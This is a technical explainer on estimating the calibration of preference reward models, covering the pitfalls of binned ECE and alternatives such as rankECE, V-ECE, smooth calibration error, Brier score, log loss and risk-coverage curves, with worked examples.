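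The confidence method also allows a quick check on a published ECE, which can't be smaller than the difference between the average confidence and the win rate. In the example, these are 76% and 70%, and the ECE equals their 6-point difference because the model is overconfident in both bins. If it were overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other, the ECE would be larger than the difference.

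### The empty middle bin

With an odd number of equal-width bins, the middle bin is centered on 50%; with five bins, for example, it covers 40–60%. A pair with a prediction of 55% in one order has a prediction of 45% in the other, so both entries fall into this bin. Their predictions average 50%, and so do their labels, because one is 1 and the other is 0. The same is true of every other pair in the bin, so the gap between the bin's average prediction and average label is always zero.

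Errors near 50% therefore disappear from the ECE. Suppose a predictor always gives its favourite a 55% chance and the favourite always wins, so the predictor is underconfident by 45 points. The ECE is 0.45 with ten bins but zero with five. With eleven bins it is 0.45 again, because the middle bin runs only from 45.5% to 54.5% (author's calculation).

This problem matters more when more predictions fall into the middle bin. With fifteen bins, the middle bin covers probabilities of 46.7–53.3%, or reward gaps of less than about 0.13. With five bins, it covers gaps of up to about 0.41. Some reward models place a large share of their predictions in this bin. When Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in more of the training pairs, the predicted probabilities became more concentrated around 50%, and *RewardUQ* reports a similar concentration in its smaller models. Using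 an even number of bins avoids the problem, and so does measuring only the confidence in the favoured response, with bins that start at 50%.

### Why published values are hard to compare

Several recent papers report an ECE for reward models, but they don't all measure the same thing. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces OPRM, a reward model that gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9 instead of a single number. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on users' reactions in chatbot conversations, without preference pairs. The table lists both papers' results alongside those of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model that Shen and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback.

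| Work | Event predicted | Test data | Recalibration before the test | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Which of two responses wins | RewardBench | None | 18.3%; 8.6% with 30% of training labels flipped |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Quality tier of a response | RewardBench | None reported | 26.7% for the baseline; 10.6% and 5.2% for two OPRM models |
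| Peng and colleagues | Whether the favoured response is the right one | RM-Bench Normal | Platt scaling on half the data | 2.8% |

The OPRM figures measure calibration on quality tiers, not on preference pairs. The researchers group the nine scores into three tiers, bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9), and compare the predicted tiers with labels that GPT-4o and human reviewers checked. The difference in accuracy between tiers and pairs confirms that these are separate tasks. The first OPRM model, with 32 billion parameters, has an accuracy of 81.0% on tiers and 91.3% on RewardBench pairs. The second, which has extra training on tier labels, is more accurate on tiers (90.9%) but less accurate on pairs (88.9%). The fall in ECE from 10.6% to 5.2% therefore shows that training on tiers improves the tier probabilities, but it is not evidence that the preference probabilities improved.

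Measuring the ordinary pairwise ECE of an OPRM model would require an extra step to account for ties, because the model's preference probability is the chance that one response's score is strictly higher than the other's. If two responses each have a 50% chance of a 7 and a 50% chance of an 8, each beats the other with a probability of only 25%, and the remaining 50% is the probability of a tie. A symmetrised test would therefore show a gap of 25 points on pairs whose responses have the same predicted score distribution. Adding half the probability of a tie to each response's probability of winning gives the correct 50% (author's calculation).

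*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports an ECE for models that judge unfinished chains of reasoning. It uses ten equal-width bins. Instead of a yes-or-no label, each target is the fraction of attempts that reach a correct answer when a language model continues from that point. There are no pairs to symmetrise.

WildReward's ECE of 2.8% is for preference pairs, but it reflects both the reward model and a fitted correction. Peng and colleagues use Platt scaling to convert the difference between two scores into a confidence. They fit the scaling on half of the RM-Bench Normal pairs and measure the ECE on the other half. This is a fair test of the corrected probabilities, but it doesn't show how far off they would have been without the correction. The other two rows of the table measure that uncorrected error.

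A correction of this kind can greatly change the ECE. The reward model described earlier, which gives its favourite 88% on every pair and is right 73% of the time, has an ECE of 0.15, and dividing its reward gaps by 2 reduces that to zero. Even a model whose score differences didn't indicate which pairs are hard could have a low ECE after Platt scaling, since the fit would set the multiplier to zero and give every favourite a probability equal to the win rate. ArmoRM, an older reward model, has an ECE of 8.8% in the same study. The comparison with WildReward is informative if both models went through the same fit, as the paper implies.

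Peng and colleagues also report how accuracy changes when they discard pairs with small score differences. Keeping only pairs with differences above 0.2 retains about half the predictions and raises accuracy to 87%. Across all pairs, the two versions of WildReward have accuracies of 77% and 78%, so accuracy on the discarded half must be between 67% and 70% (author's calculation). This result is useful to a developer who wants to send the doubtful half to a better judge, but it is evidence of discrimination, not calibration, since multiplying all the scores and the threshold by ten would keep the same pairs and the same 87%.

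The differences here must be absolute, meaning the higher score minus the lower one. If the researchers had subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and kept only positive differences, only correct predictions would have remained, and the accuracy would have been 100%. The same applies to the Platt fit. If the chosen response always came first, every label would be 1, and the fit would raise the offset without limit, pushing every predicted probability towards 1.

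ECE can depend heavily on training data. Shen and colleagues report that flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback cut ECE by more than half, from 18.3% to 8.6%, while a comparable model kept about 94% of its accuracy on held-out pairs. Since the flipped labels pulled predictions towards 50%, the improvement suggests that the original model was overconfident. A developer could get a similar effect by raising the temperature, without damaging the training data.

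Binning can also make ECEs from two papers incomparable, even when both use the same number of bins. The favoured response always has a probability of at least 50%, so ten bins between 0% and 100% leave only five for its confidence, whereas ten bins between 50% and 100% are half as wide. The tiers complicate this further, because the most probable of three tiers can have a probability as low as 33%. Comparing two reward models by ECE therefore requires the same test pairs, labels and bins, and either raw probabilities for both or the same correction method fitted on the same held-out data.

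The order of the responses can also make it unclear what a paper measured. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, train reward models on comparisons between simulated robot movements. The labels are synthetic, sampled from a Bradley-Terry model with known rewards, and about 5–15% of them favour the movement with the lower reward. A predictor that output the true probabilities would therefore have an average confidence of 85–95%, much higher than one would expect for human judgements of chatbot responses.

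In Zhou and Biyik's data, the preferred movement always comes second, and the label is always 1. They give this as the reason their reliability diagrams, which have ten bins between 0% and 100%, cover only half of the range. The fixed label alone can't explain this, because a predictor that picks the wrong movement gives the preferred one a probability below 50%. The confidence method does produce a half-diagram. If they used that method, their ECE is valid, and the missing half would only have repeated the other. If they instead compared the raw predictions with labels of 1, their ECE is one minus the average prediction.

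The distinction affects their conclusion that PreferenceEKF, their method for tracking uncertainty in the model's parameters, has the lowest ECE of the five methods they tested. They measured this on one task, with three training runs per method. Their other measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between prediction and label. It is the same whichever item in the pair comes first, because (1 − p)² = (0 − (1 − p))². PreferenceEKF had the second-best Brier score, behind an ensemble of five reward models that selected its own training comparisons.

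## How far a measured calibration error can be trusted

A predictor's true ECE depends on how often people prefer the response it favours, at every probability it can give. A published ECE is an estimate from a finite test set. It can be too low, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel, or too high, because chance variation in the labels looks like miscalibration. Using more bins reduces the cancelling but increases the effect of chance.

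Both effects are easiest to see when each pair is counted once and binned by the predictor's confidence in the response it favours. Five bins between 50% and 100% then give the same ECE as ten bins on a symmetrised test set.

### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Suppose the 60–70% bin contains two kinds of pair in equal numbers. In one kind, the predictor gives its favourite a 62% chance of winning, and the favourite wins 67% of the time. In the other, it gives its favourite a 68% chance, and the favourite wins 63% of the time. Every prediction is off by 5 percentage points, but the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 65%, so the bin's gap is zero and a larger test set would not reveal the error.

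Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, describe binning as replacing the predictor with a coarser one that gives every pair in a bin the bin's average prediction. The coarser predictor's calibration error is never larger than the original's, so with unlimited data, a binned ECE is either equal to the true value or below it.

Calibration errors cancel within a bin only if the predicted probabilities are too high in one part of the bin and too low in another. This is mainly a risk when the calibration curve crosses the diagonal repeatedly. The errors do not cancel for a reward model whose reward gaps are all twice as large as they should be, because it is overconfident at every predicted probability above 50%.

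### Chance that looks like miscalibration

Suppose a perfectly calibrated predictor gives its favourites a 75% chance on 200 pairs. It can expect 150 wins, but chance typically moves the count by about 6, or 3 percentage points. Because ECE takes absolute values, 144 wins and 156 wins both add a 3-point gap. The average gap that chance alone produces in a bin is about

0.8 × √(c(1 − c) / m)

where c is the confidence and m is the number of pairs in the bin. (This and the other calculations on noise are the author's, and use the normal approximation.)

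A perfectly calibrated predictor has an average measured ECE of 0.022 on 1,000 pairs with independent labels, spread evenly over five bins with confidences of about 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy in these bins average 2.8, 2.7, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points. The resulting ECE is nearly half of the 0.05 limit that *RewardUQ* applies on a validation set of about this size. With five bins, this average ECE cannot exceed about 0.028, and it drops to 0.013 if all the pairs fall in the 50–60% bin.

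The noise grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The table gives the average measured ECE of a perfectly calibrated predictor whose confidences are spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Confidence bins | 1,000 pairs | 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.044 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.070 | 0.022 |

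*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an extreme example with nine predictions. Increasing the number of bins from five to ten leaves half of them empty and two with only one prediction each.

Chance adds much less to a large calibration error than to a small one. If the true gap in a bin is 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, the measured gap averages 5.1 points. If the true gap is zero, the same noise produces an average measured gap of 2.4 points. The estimate is therefore least reliable for well-calibrated models, which a developer would most like to select.

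To find the noise level for a particular test set, an evaluator can keep the predictions, repeatedly draw new labels at random with the predicted probabilities, and recompute the ECE each time. The results show which values a perfectly calibrated predictor would get with the same bins and number of pairs.

### Earlier work on the bias

Research on classifiers identified these problems years before *RewardUQ*. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues compared binned estimates with known true errors and found that the bias was larger for better-calibrated models, especially in small samples. They also pointed out that an estimator that is always positive cannot be unbiased when the true error is zero.

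One remedy is to give every bin the same number of predictions and to use as many bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from each bin to the next. This method chose a nearly optimal number of bins for a miscalibrated model, but it did not choose well for a perfectly calibrated one, where the best number was four or fewer.

The bias can also distort comparisons between models. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues derived the bias for a version of ECE that squares the gaps, and showed that with enough bins, higher accuracy reduces it for models that are more than 50% accurate. Suppose two preference predictors are calibrated, one with a constant confidence of 60% and the other with 90%. On 1,000 pairs, their measured ECEs average 0.012 and 0.008, although both true values are zero (author's calculation). The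 more accurate predictor looks better calibrated because its results vary less.

In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper limits on the bias for bins of equal width and for bins with equal numbers of predictions, and worked out how many bins minimise it. As Chatterjee and Barber report, the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the sample size, so a test set eight times as large justifies only twice as many bins.

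Other researchers subtract the expected noise. Even if the true gap in a bin is zero, the squared measured gap averages c(1 − c)/m, which an evaluator can estimate and remove. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues developed such an estimator, with a confidence interval, in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024). It corrects for chance but not for errors that cancel within a bin, so for a miscalibrated model its average still differs from the true squared error by an amount that shrinks as the bins get narrower.

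### Why no estimator works for every distribution

All these methods assume that pairs with similar predictions have similar gaps between the stated probability and the true frequency, and some such assumption is unavoidable. Chatterjee and Barber show this for the squared calibration error, which is the average of the squared gap. If a predictor's outputs cover an interval around some value c, then in the worst case any estimator's average is off by at least c(1 − c)/2, however large the test set. At c = 60% this is 0.12, while a predictor that is off by 10 points everywhere has a squared calibration error of only 0.01.

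An example shows where this number comes from (the illustration is the author's). Suppose a predictor's confidences all lie very close to 60%. In one world, each favourite wins at random with a 60% chance, and the predictor is almost perfectly calibrated. In another world, every exact value, such as 60.1372%, has a fixed result. Favourites always win at a randomly chosen 60% of these values and always lose at the others. The true frequency at any value is then 100% or 0%, and the squared error is

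0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

A test set rarely contains exactly the same probability twice, so data from the two worlds look the same. An estimator's average estimate is therefore the same in both, but the true calibration errors are 0 and 0.24. That average must be off by at least 0.12 in one of them.

A reward model is unlikely to behave like the predictor in the second world. The result rules out a guarantee without assumptions, but it does not rule out accurate estimates when the calibration gap changes gradually with the prediction. This is why proofs for newer estimators either assume some smoothness or establish only a lower bound.

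### rankECE: multiplying neighbouring errors

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure without bins, called rankECE. The evaluator sorts the cases by predicted probability and computes each case's error, which is the label minus the prediction. The next step is to multiply each error by the one that follows it in the list and average the products:

rankECE = (1/n) × sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁), for i from 1 to n − 1

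The "rank" in the name refers to the order of one model's predictions. The measure does not rank models, and it is unrelated to *RewardUQ*'s ranking score.

Multiplying two errors avoids the noise that comes from squaring one. Suppose two neighbouring pairs both have a confidence of 70%, while favourites at this level win only 60% of the time. Each error is +0.3 with probability 0.6 and −0.7 with probability 0.4, so it averages −0.1. Because the two results are independent, the product of the errors averages (−0.1)² = 0.01, the squared calibration error. The square of a single error averages 0.25, since it also contains the 0.24 that comes from the randomness of the outcome. (The numbers are the author's.)

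In practice, neighbouring predictions differ slightly, and their true gaps may differ too. The expected value of rankECE is then the average product of neighbouring gaps. A product of two numbers is never larger than the average of their squares, so the expected value cannot exceed the true squared error. Chatterjee and Barber also prove that the expected value is never negative and that, with at least four cases, it is zero only if the predictor is perfectly calibrated. These results hold for the average over many test sets, but the value from a single test set can be negative or exceed the true squared error.

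rankECE falls short when the gap changes a lot between neighbours. Chatterjee and Barber show that the shortfall is at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls as the prediction goes from 0 to 1. In one of their examples the gap switches repeatedly between +20 and −20 points, so the true squared error is 0.04. With 25 such cycles and 10,000 cases, their formulas put the expected rankECE between 0.038 and 0.04, while a measure with five bins would have an expected value of at most 0.008 even without noise (author's calculation). With 10,000 cycles and only 1,000 cases, neighbours usually lie in different cycles, and rankECE also misses almost the whole error.

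Tests of rankECE used nine simulated calibration curves and four published sentiment classifiers, the latter on Amazon and Yelp reviews. In the simulations, rankECE approached the true squared error quickly as the sample grew. Estimates from ten fixed bins missed much of the error on oscillating curves, and estimates from bins of about 20 cases each stayed too high. On the reviews, ten bins worked well for two classifiers and inconsistently for the other two, while rankECE stayed close to the reference value for all four. The reference was itself a binned estimate, corrected for noise and computed on 50,000 reviews.

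Those results are averages over 100 repeated samples, so they show bias but not how much a single estimate varies. That variation can be larger than the error being measured. Chatterjee and Barber derive the distribution of rankECE for a perfectly calibrated predictor, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.006 for 1,000 pairs with evenly spread confidences. A predictor that is off by 5 percentage points everywhere has a squared error of 0.0025. Their large-sample test for miscalibration, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, would miss this error about nine times in ten (author's calculations).

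Five bins with the noise subtracted would give a standard deviation of about 0.0006 for the same calibrated predictor, a tenth as much. Chatterjee and Barber compare rankECE to bins of two cases each, and averaging 200 labels removes far more noise than averaging two. Wide bins with a noise correction are the better choice on 1,000 pairs when the gap changes slowly. rankECE becomes useful with much larger test sets, or when an evaluator suspects that errors cancel within bins.

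### Using rankECE on preference pairs

Symmetrising the test set violates the independence assumption behind rankECE, because a pair and its flipped copy have equal and opposite errors.

Including the mirrored copies has a negligible effect on the value itself. Two neighbours above 50% have mirrored copies below 50%, whose errors have the opposite signs. The minus signs cancel when the two errors are multiplied, so each product appears twice. The only new product comes from the middle of the list, where the pair closest to 50% is next to its own copy. This product is minus the square of that pair's error, or about −0.25, and it lowers the result by about 0.0001 for 1,000 pairs.

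A user who counts 2,000 entries instead of 1,000 pairs will underestimate the standard deviation by a factor of √2. A test for miscalibration meant to give 5% false alarms would then give about 12% (author's derivation).

The evaluator can solve this by tossing a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as A, and keeping only that version. If the original pairs are independent, the 1,000 resulting entries are too, and each is equally likely to come from either half of the symmetrised set. The true calibration error is therefore the same as for the symmetrised set, and Chatterjee and Barber's results apply with n = 1,000.

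As with binned ECE, the value then depends slightly on the shuffle. Sorting the pairs by the predicted probability of the likelier winner also gives one entry per pair, without this randomness. It also confines the predictions to half the range, so neighbouring predictions are closer together. Neither method makes overlapping pairs, such as the 36 from one ranking of nine responses, independent, so an evaluator should use only one pair from each ranking.

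Reward models rarely produce exact ties, but a judge that gives whole-number scores will produce many. Chatterjee and Barber either break ties at random or average over all possible orders.

### V-ECE: a lower bound from held-out pairs

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from another way of writing ECE. Suppose an evaluator knew whether each predicted probability was too low or too high. Averaging

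direction × (label − prediction)

with a direction of +1 where the prediction is too low and −1 where it is too high, would give the true ECE in expectation. For a prediction of 70% and a true frequency of 60%, the direction is −1 and the average is −(0.6 − 0.7) = 0.1. Choosing the wrong direction would give −0.1, so a mistake can only lower the average.

V-ECE estimates the directions from data. It divides the test set into five parts and fits a recalibration function, which maps each prediction to a corrected probability, on four of them. On the remaining part, the direction is +1 where the function would raise the prediction and −1 where it would lower it. V-ECE repeats this for each part and averages the results. Because each function is fitted without the labels used to measure the error, the expected value of V-ECE cannot exceed the true ECE. Binned ECE has one direction per bin, but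 it uses the same labels to set the direction and to measure the gap, so it counts chance variation as error.

The lower bound holds for any recalibration function, including temperature scaling. The default function is more flexible. It fits a temperature first, then corrects the result with a collection of decision trees. Estimating the absolute error only requires getting the direction of the correction right. The squared error is harder to estimate because the size must also be right. The same method can split the ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts that add up to the total.

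On a symmetrised test set, both copies of a pair must go into the same part. Otherwise the function is fitted to a pair's result in one copy and then applied to the other, and the lower bound no longer holds. Entering each pair only once avoids the problem.

Berta and colleagues tested V-ECE on the predictions of 176 yes-or-no classifiers. They learned a realistic calibration curve for each classifier and drew new labels from it, so that they would know the true error. The median true ECE was only 0.012. A version of V-ECE with a simple recalibration curve estimated this ordinary ECE more accurately than the other estimators they compared. The default version tied with several others, including an ECE with 15 bins of equal size.

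The direction of the errors differed more. Most methods that fit and evaluate on the same data overestimated the true ECE in 69–98% of trials, compared with 13–34% for the V-ECE variants. The default V-ECE variant's median estimate was 84% of the true ECE, but only 37% of the true squared error. Berta and colleagues also found that methods that fit and evaluate on the same data were better at ordering the eight classifiers for each dataset by their ECE. This matters for comparing reward models, because a method can overestimate every model's error and still rank them correctly if it overestimates them all by similar amounts.

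The classifiers in this benchmark classified tabular data, and those in Chatterjee and Barber's study classified sentences, so neither study shows how well the estimators work on preference pairs. The studies also do not compare rankECE with V-ECE.

### When a tiny change transforms the error

Even if ECE could be estimated perfectly, a negligible change in the predictions can make its true value jump. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives an example with two equally common cases, one whose label is always 0 and one whose label is always 1. A predictor that assigns both cases a 50% probability of label 1 has an ECE of zero. If it instead assigns 49.99% to the first and 50.01% to the second, its ECE is 0.4999.

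A symmetrised test set contains each pair and its flipped copy. A reward model that gives every response the same reward predicts 50% for all of them and has an ECE of zero. Raising the reward of each preferred response by 0.0004 moves its probability to 50.01% and produces almost the largest ECE possible for predictions this close to 50%. Binning can hide this error, because an odd number of equal-width bins puts each pair and its flipped copy in the same bin, where their errors cancel.

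Smooth calibration error avoids the jump by replacing the directions of +1 and −1 with weights between −1 and 1 that change only gradually. If two predictions differ by 0.0002, their weights can differ by at most 0.0002. The measure is the largest absolute average of weight × (label − prediction) that such weights can produce. In the example it is about 0.00005 (author's calculation). Gopalan and Hu prove that changing the predictions by some average amount changes the smooth calibration error by at most twice that amount. Smooth calibration error can also be estimated efficiently from samples, unlike the true ECE.

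Distance from calibration measures how far the predictions would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. In the example, this distance is at most 0.0001, because moving both predictions to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated. Smooth calibration error is within a factor of two of a closely related distance. Berta and colleagues' benchmark also included Smooth-ECE, a similarly named method that averages over nearby predictions instead of using bins.

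This approach has a weakness on preference data. A constant 50% counts as calibrated, so a predictor's distance from calibration can't exceed the average distance of its predictions from 50%. A developer could therefore push it towards zero by dividing all rewards by a large number, which moves every prediction towards 50%. If the responses a reward model favours win 73% of the time, its ECE would then approach 0.23, because the model would give them barely more than a 50% chance of winning (author's derivation). The smaller models in *RewardUQ* would also have a small distance from calibration, because their predictions cluster around 50%.

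| Measure | What it measures | What is guaranteed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binned ECE | Average absolute gap | No one-sided bound | Cancelling and noise both depend on the bins |
| rankECE | Average squared gap | Expected value never above the true one | Very noisy on small test sets |
| V-ECE | Average absolute gap, among others | Expected value never above the true one, before negative results are set to zero | Too low if the recalibration function is poor |
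| Smooth calibration error | Largest error that gradual weights detect | Small changes in predictions have small effects | Lenient near 50% |
| Distance from calibration | Smallest average change that would calibrate the predictor | Small changes in predictions have small effects | Lenient near 50% |

The right kind of measure depends on how a developer uses the probabilities. Gopalan and Hu show that, if payoffs range from 0 to 1, someone who acts on predictions as if they were calibrated loses at most twice the true ECE compared with the best use of the same predictions. A small smooth calibration error does not guarantee a similar limit for decisions with a sharp cut-off. For example, a rule that sends pairs with a confidence below 60% to a slower judge would send every pair from the reward model that gives every preferred response 50.01%, even though that model is always right.

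## What calibration error leaves out, and scores that include it

Even if a developer could measure ECE exactly, with no bins and no noise, it would be zero for every calibrated predictor, however little the predictor can tell about a given pair. Three predictors tested on the same large set of preference pairs show how much this hides. (All calculations on them are the author's.)

- Predictor A gives 50% on every pair.
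- Predictor B gives its favoured response 80% on every pair, and the favourite wins 80% of the time.
- Predictor C gives its favourite 95% on half the pairs and 65% on the other half, and the favourites win 95% and 65% of the time.

All three predictors have an ECE of zero. The win rate distinguishes predictor A, which never favours either response, from the other two, but it is 80% for both B and C. Only C's probabilities indicate which answers are less reliable. With C, a developer who can send only half the pairs to a slower judge would send the 65% pairs and keep the other half, where 5% of the answers are wrong. B's probabilities give no basis for choosing which pairs to send, so about 20% of the answers the developer keeps would be wrong.

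On a finite test set, ECE ranks the three predictors in the wrong order. With 1,000 pairs, chance alone produces an average measured ECE of about 0.010 for predictor B and 0.012 for predictor C, while predictor A's is exactly zero if the test set is symmetrised. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a predictor that always outputs 50% has a measured ECE that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, while a predictor that reports the true probabilities has a measured ECE of at least 1/3. An error that large can arise when every case has a different predicted probability and the evaluator uses no bins.

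### Collapsing a real model into predictor B

Replacing all of a working model's confidences with its average accuracy turns it into predictor B. This brings ECE to zero and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it discards all the model's information about which cases were hard. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) describe this modification in *JUCAL*, a study of how to calibrate groups of classifiers, and call it absurd, though they still treat a very high ECE as a sign of inaccurate uncertainty estimates. In their experiments, a method that rescales each classifier before averaging them came second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on ECE.

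*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) raises the same objection in work on process reward models, which estimate whether an unfinished chain of reasoning will reach a correct answer. It argues that binned measures can unfairly reward "predictor collapse", in which a model returns the average success rate whatever the input.

### Two scores that reward the true probability

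The Brier score and log loss both judge each prediction against its own outcome, without grouping. With p for the probability that the first-listed response wins, and y = 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't,

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Log loss = average of −log(probability given to the result that occurred)

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. A prediction of 70% adds 0.09 to the Brier total if the response wins and 0.49 if it loses. For log loss, the amounts are 0.36 and 1.20.

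Both scores are proper, which means that no other prediction has a better expected score than the true probability. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the response wins with true probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on the prediction, and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost something on average. For log loss, the expected cost of stating p instead of q is

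q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which is also zero only when p = q. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as the average absolute difference between p and y. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. If q is 60%, that equals 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest at p = 100%, so the predictor gets its best score by exaggerating. This score is the same quantity as the faulty "ECE" that results when the preferred response always comes first.

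### Splitting the Brier score

The same algebra separates calibration from the rest of the score. Take all the entries in a symmetrised test set that receive the same prediction p, and let f be the share in which the first-listed response wins. The average squared error in this group is

(p − f)² + f(1 − f)

and f(1 − f) can be rewritten as 1/4 − (f − 1/2)². Averaging over all groups gives

Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − 1/2)² + 1/4

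The first term is the squared calibration error. The middle term, called resolution, measures how far the outcome frequencies in the predictor's groups are from the overall frequency of 50%. Resolution is a measure of discrimination, and it is subtracted because better discrimination lowers the Brier score. The 1/4 is outcome uncertainty, the score of a predictor that always gives the overall frequency. In other fields the overall frequency m varies between datasets, so resolution is measured from m and outcome uncertainty is m(1 − m). On a symmetrised test set m is always 1/2, so outcome uncertainty is 0.25 and a Brier score above that is worse than predictor A's.

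The table adds a fourth predictor, an inflated copy of C with every reward multiplied by 2.9. It favours the same responses as C but gives them probabilities of 99.98% and 86% instead of 95% and 65%, so its ECE is 0.129.

| Predictor | Calibration error (squared) | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.500 |
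| C | 0 | 0.1125 | 0.25 | 0.1375 | 0.423 |
| Inflated C | 0.023 | 0.1125 | 0.25 | 0.160 | 0.605 |

Predictor B's resolution is 0.3², since its groups win 80% and 20% of the time. Predictor C's is the average of 0.45² and 0.15².

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the history of the split. In 1963 Sanders published a version for the Brier score that combined resolution and outcome uncertainty into one term, called refinement. Murphy separated the two in 1973, and in 2009 Bröcker extended both versions to proper scores in general. For log loss, the calibration term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prediction and frequency.

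*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) shows that no proper score has ECE's absolute gap as its calibration term. The squared version is the calibration term of the Brier score, so the Brier score is an upper limit on it, as *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) points out. ECE therefore can't exceed the square root of the Brier score. For preferences this limit is too loose to be useful, because disagreement among annotators keeps Brier scores high. A Brier score of 0.16, for example, guarantees only that ECE is at most 0.40.

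The total score can be computed without bins, but splitting it requires some estimate of f. Ferrer and Ramos explain that without one, if every prediction in the test set is unique, f is always 0 or 1 and f(1 − f) is zero everywhere. The entire Brier score then counts as calibration error, and the model appears to have perfect discrimination.

### Whether the scores catch a collapsed model

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) estimated the accuracy of a widely downloaded image classifier on 10,000 images. They then used that number as its confidence on each of 40,000 other images and compared the result with temperature scaling.

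| Version of the classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Average accuracy as every confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The collapsed version would rank first in a comparison that used only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported only these two measures or close variants, but do not dispute those papers' findings.

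Preference data would show a smaller jump in log loss. The classifier chooses among 1,000 classes, and the collapsed version spreads its leftover 15% evenly over the other 999, so the true class gets almost no probability whenever the model is wrong. This spreading accounts for about 1.03 of the 1.45 (author's calculation). With only two responses, all the leftover probability goes to the other one, and the log loss would be 0.42.

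The results of Lin and colleagues can be used to estimate how much collapse would raise a real reward model's log loss. Their Bradley-Terry models had a win rate of 73.6% and a log loss of 0.514 after temperature scaling. A predictor that chose the same favourites but gave each of them 73.6% would have a log loss of about 0.577 (author's calculation). The models' log loss is about 0.06 lower because they are more confident on some pairs than on others. This improvement is about half the 0.116 gained by giving every favourite 73.6% instead of 50%, and an evaluator who looks only at win rate and ECE would miss it.

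A less accurate model can also have a lower ECE without anyone having tampered with it. *RCProb* (2026) compares methods that compress large collections of decision trees into readable rules. The method with the lowest ECE had an average confidence of 72.3% and an accuracy of 71.7%. RCProb, the method the paper introduces, was more overconfident, with an average confidence of 91.0% and an accuracy of 86.1%, but its Brier score and log loss were much better. The paper's statistical tests did not establish that the methods' ECEs differed.

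### Scores that use only the order of confidence

Another group of scores measures only whether a predictor is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, regardless of the size of the probabilities. The best known is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers a confidence threshold step by step and plots the share of right predictions above it against the share of wrong predictions above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

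Predictor B's confidence never varies, so every comparison is a tie and the area is 0.5. Predictor C assigns 95% confidence to 59% of its right predictions but only 12.5% of its wrong ones, and its area is 0.73.

This differs from the ROC area that most software reports, which measures how well the predictions separate entries labelled 1 from entries labelled 0. On a symmetrised test set, that area is 0.80 for predictor B and 0.875 for predictor C, because picking the right favourite also raises it. Heiss and colleagues use a version of this second area, averaged over classes.

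The right-versus-wrong ROC area is a poor way to compare predictors that differ in accuracy. Suppose an improved version of predictor C is right on 85% of its harder half instead of 65%, and adjusts its confidence to match. The new version is better in every way that matters to a developer, but its ROC area falls from 0.73 to 0.64 because its accuracy and confidence now differ less between the two halves.

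The risk-coverage curve avoids this problem. The evaluator sorts the pairs from most to least confident, keeps the top share (the coverage), and plots the error rate among the pairs kept (the risk).

| Coverage | Risk, predictor B | Risk, predictor C |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
| 75% | 20% | 15% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

The area under this curve is the average error rate over all levels of coverage. It is 0.20 for predictor B, 0.096 for predictor C and 0.065 for the improved version of C, so it ranks the three correctly. Heiss and colleagues report this quantity as the area over a "rejection-accuracy" curve.

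Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant changes neither curve. The same response in each pair still has the higher reward, and the order of confidence stays the same because every reward gap scales by the same factor. Inflated C therefore has the same curves as C, and no temperature can improve them.

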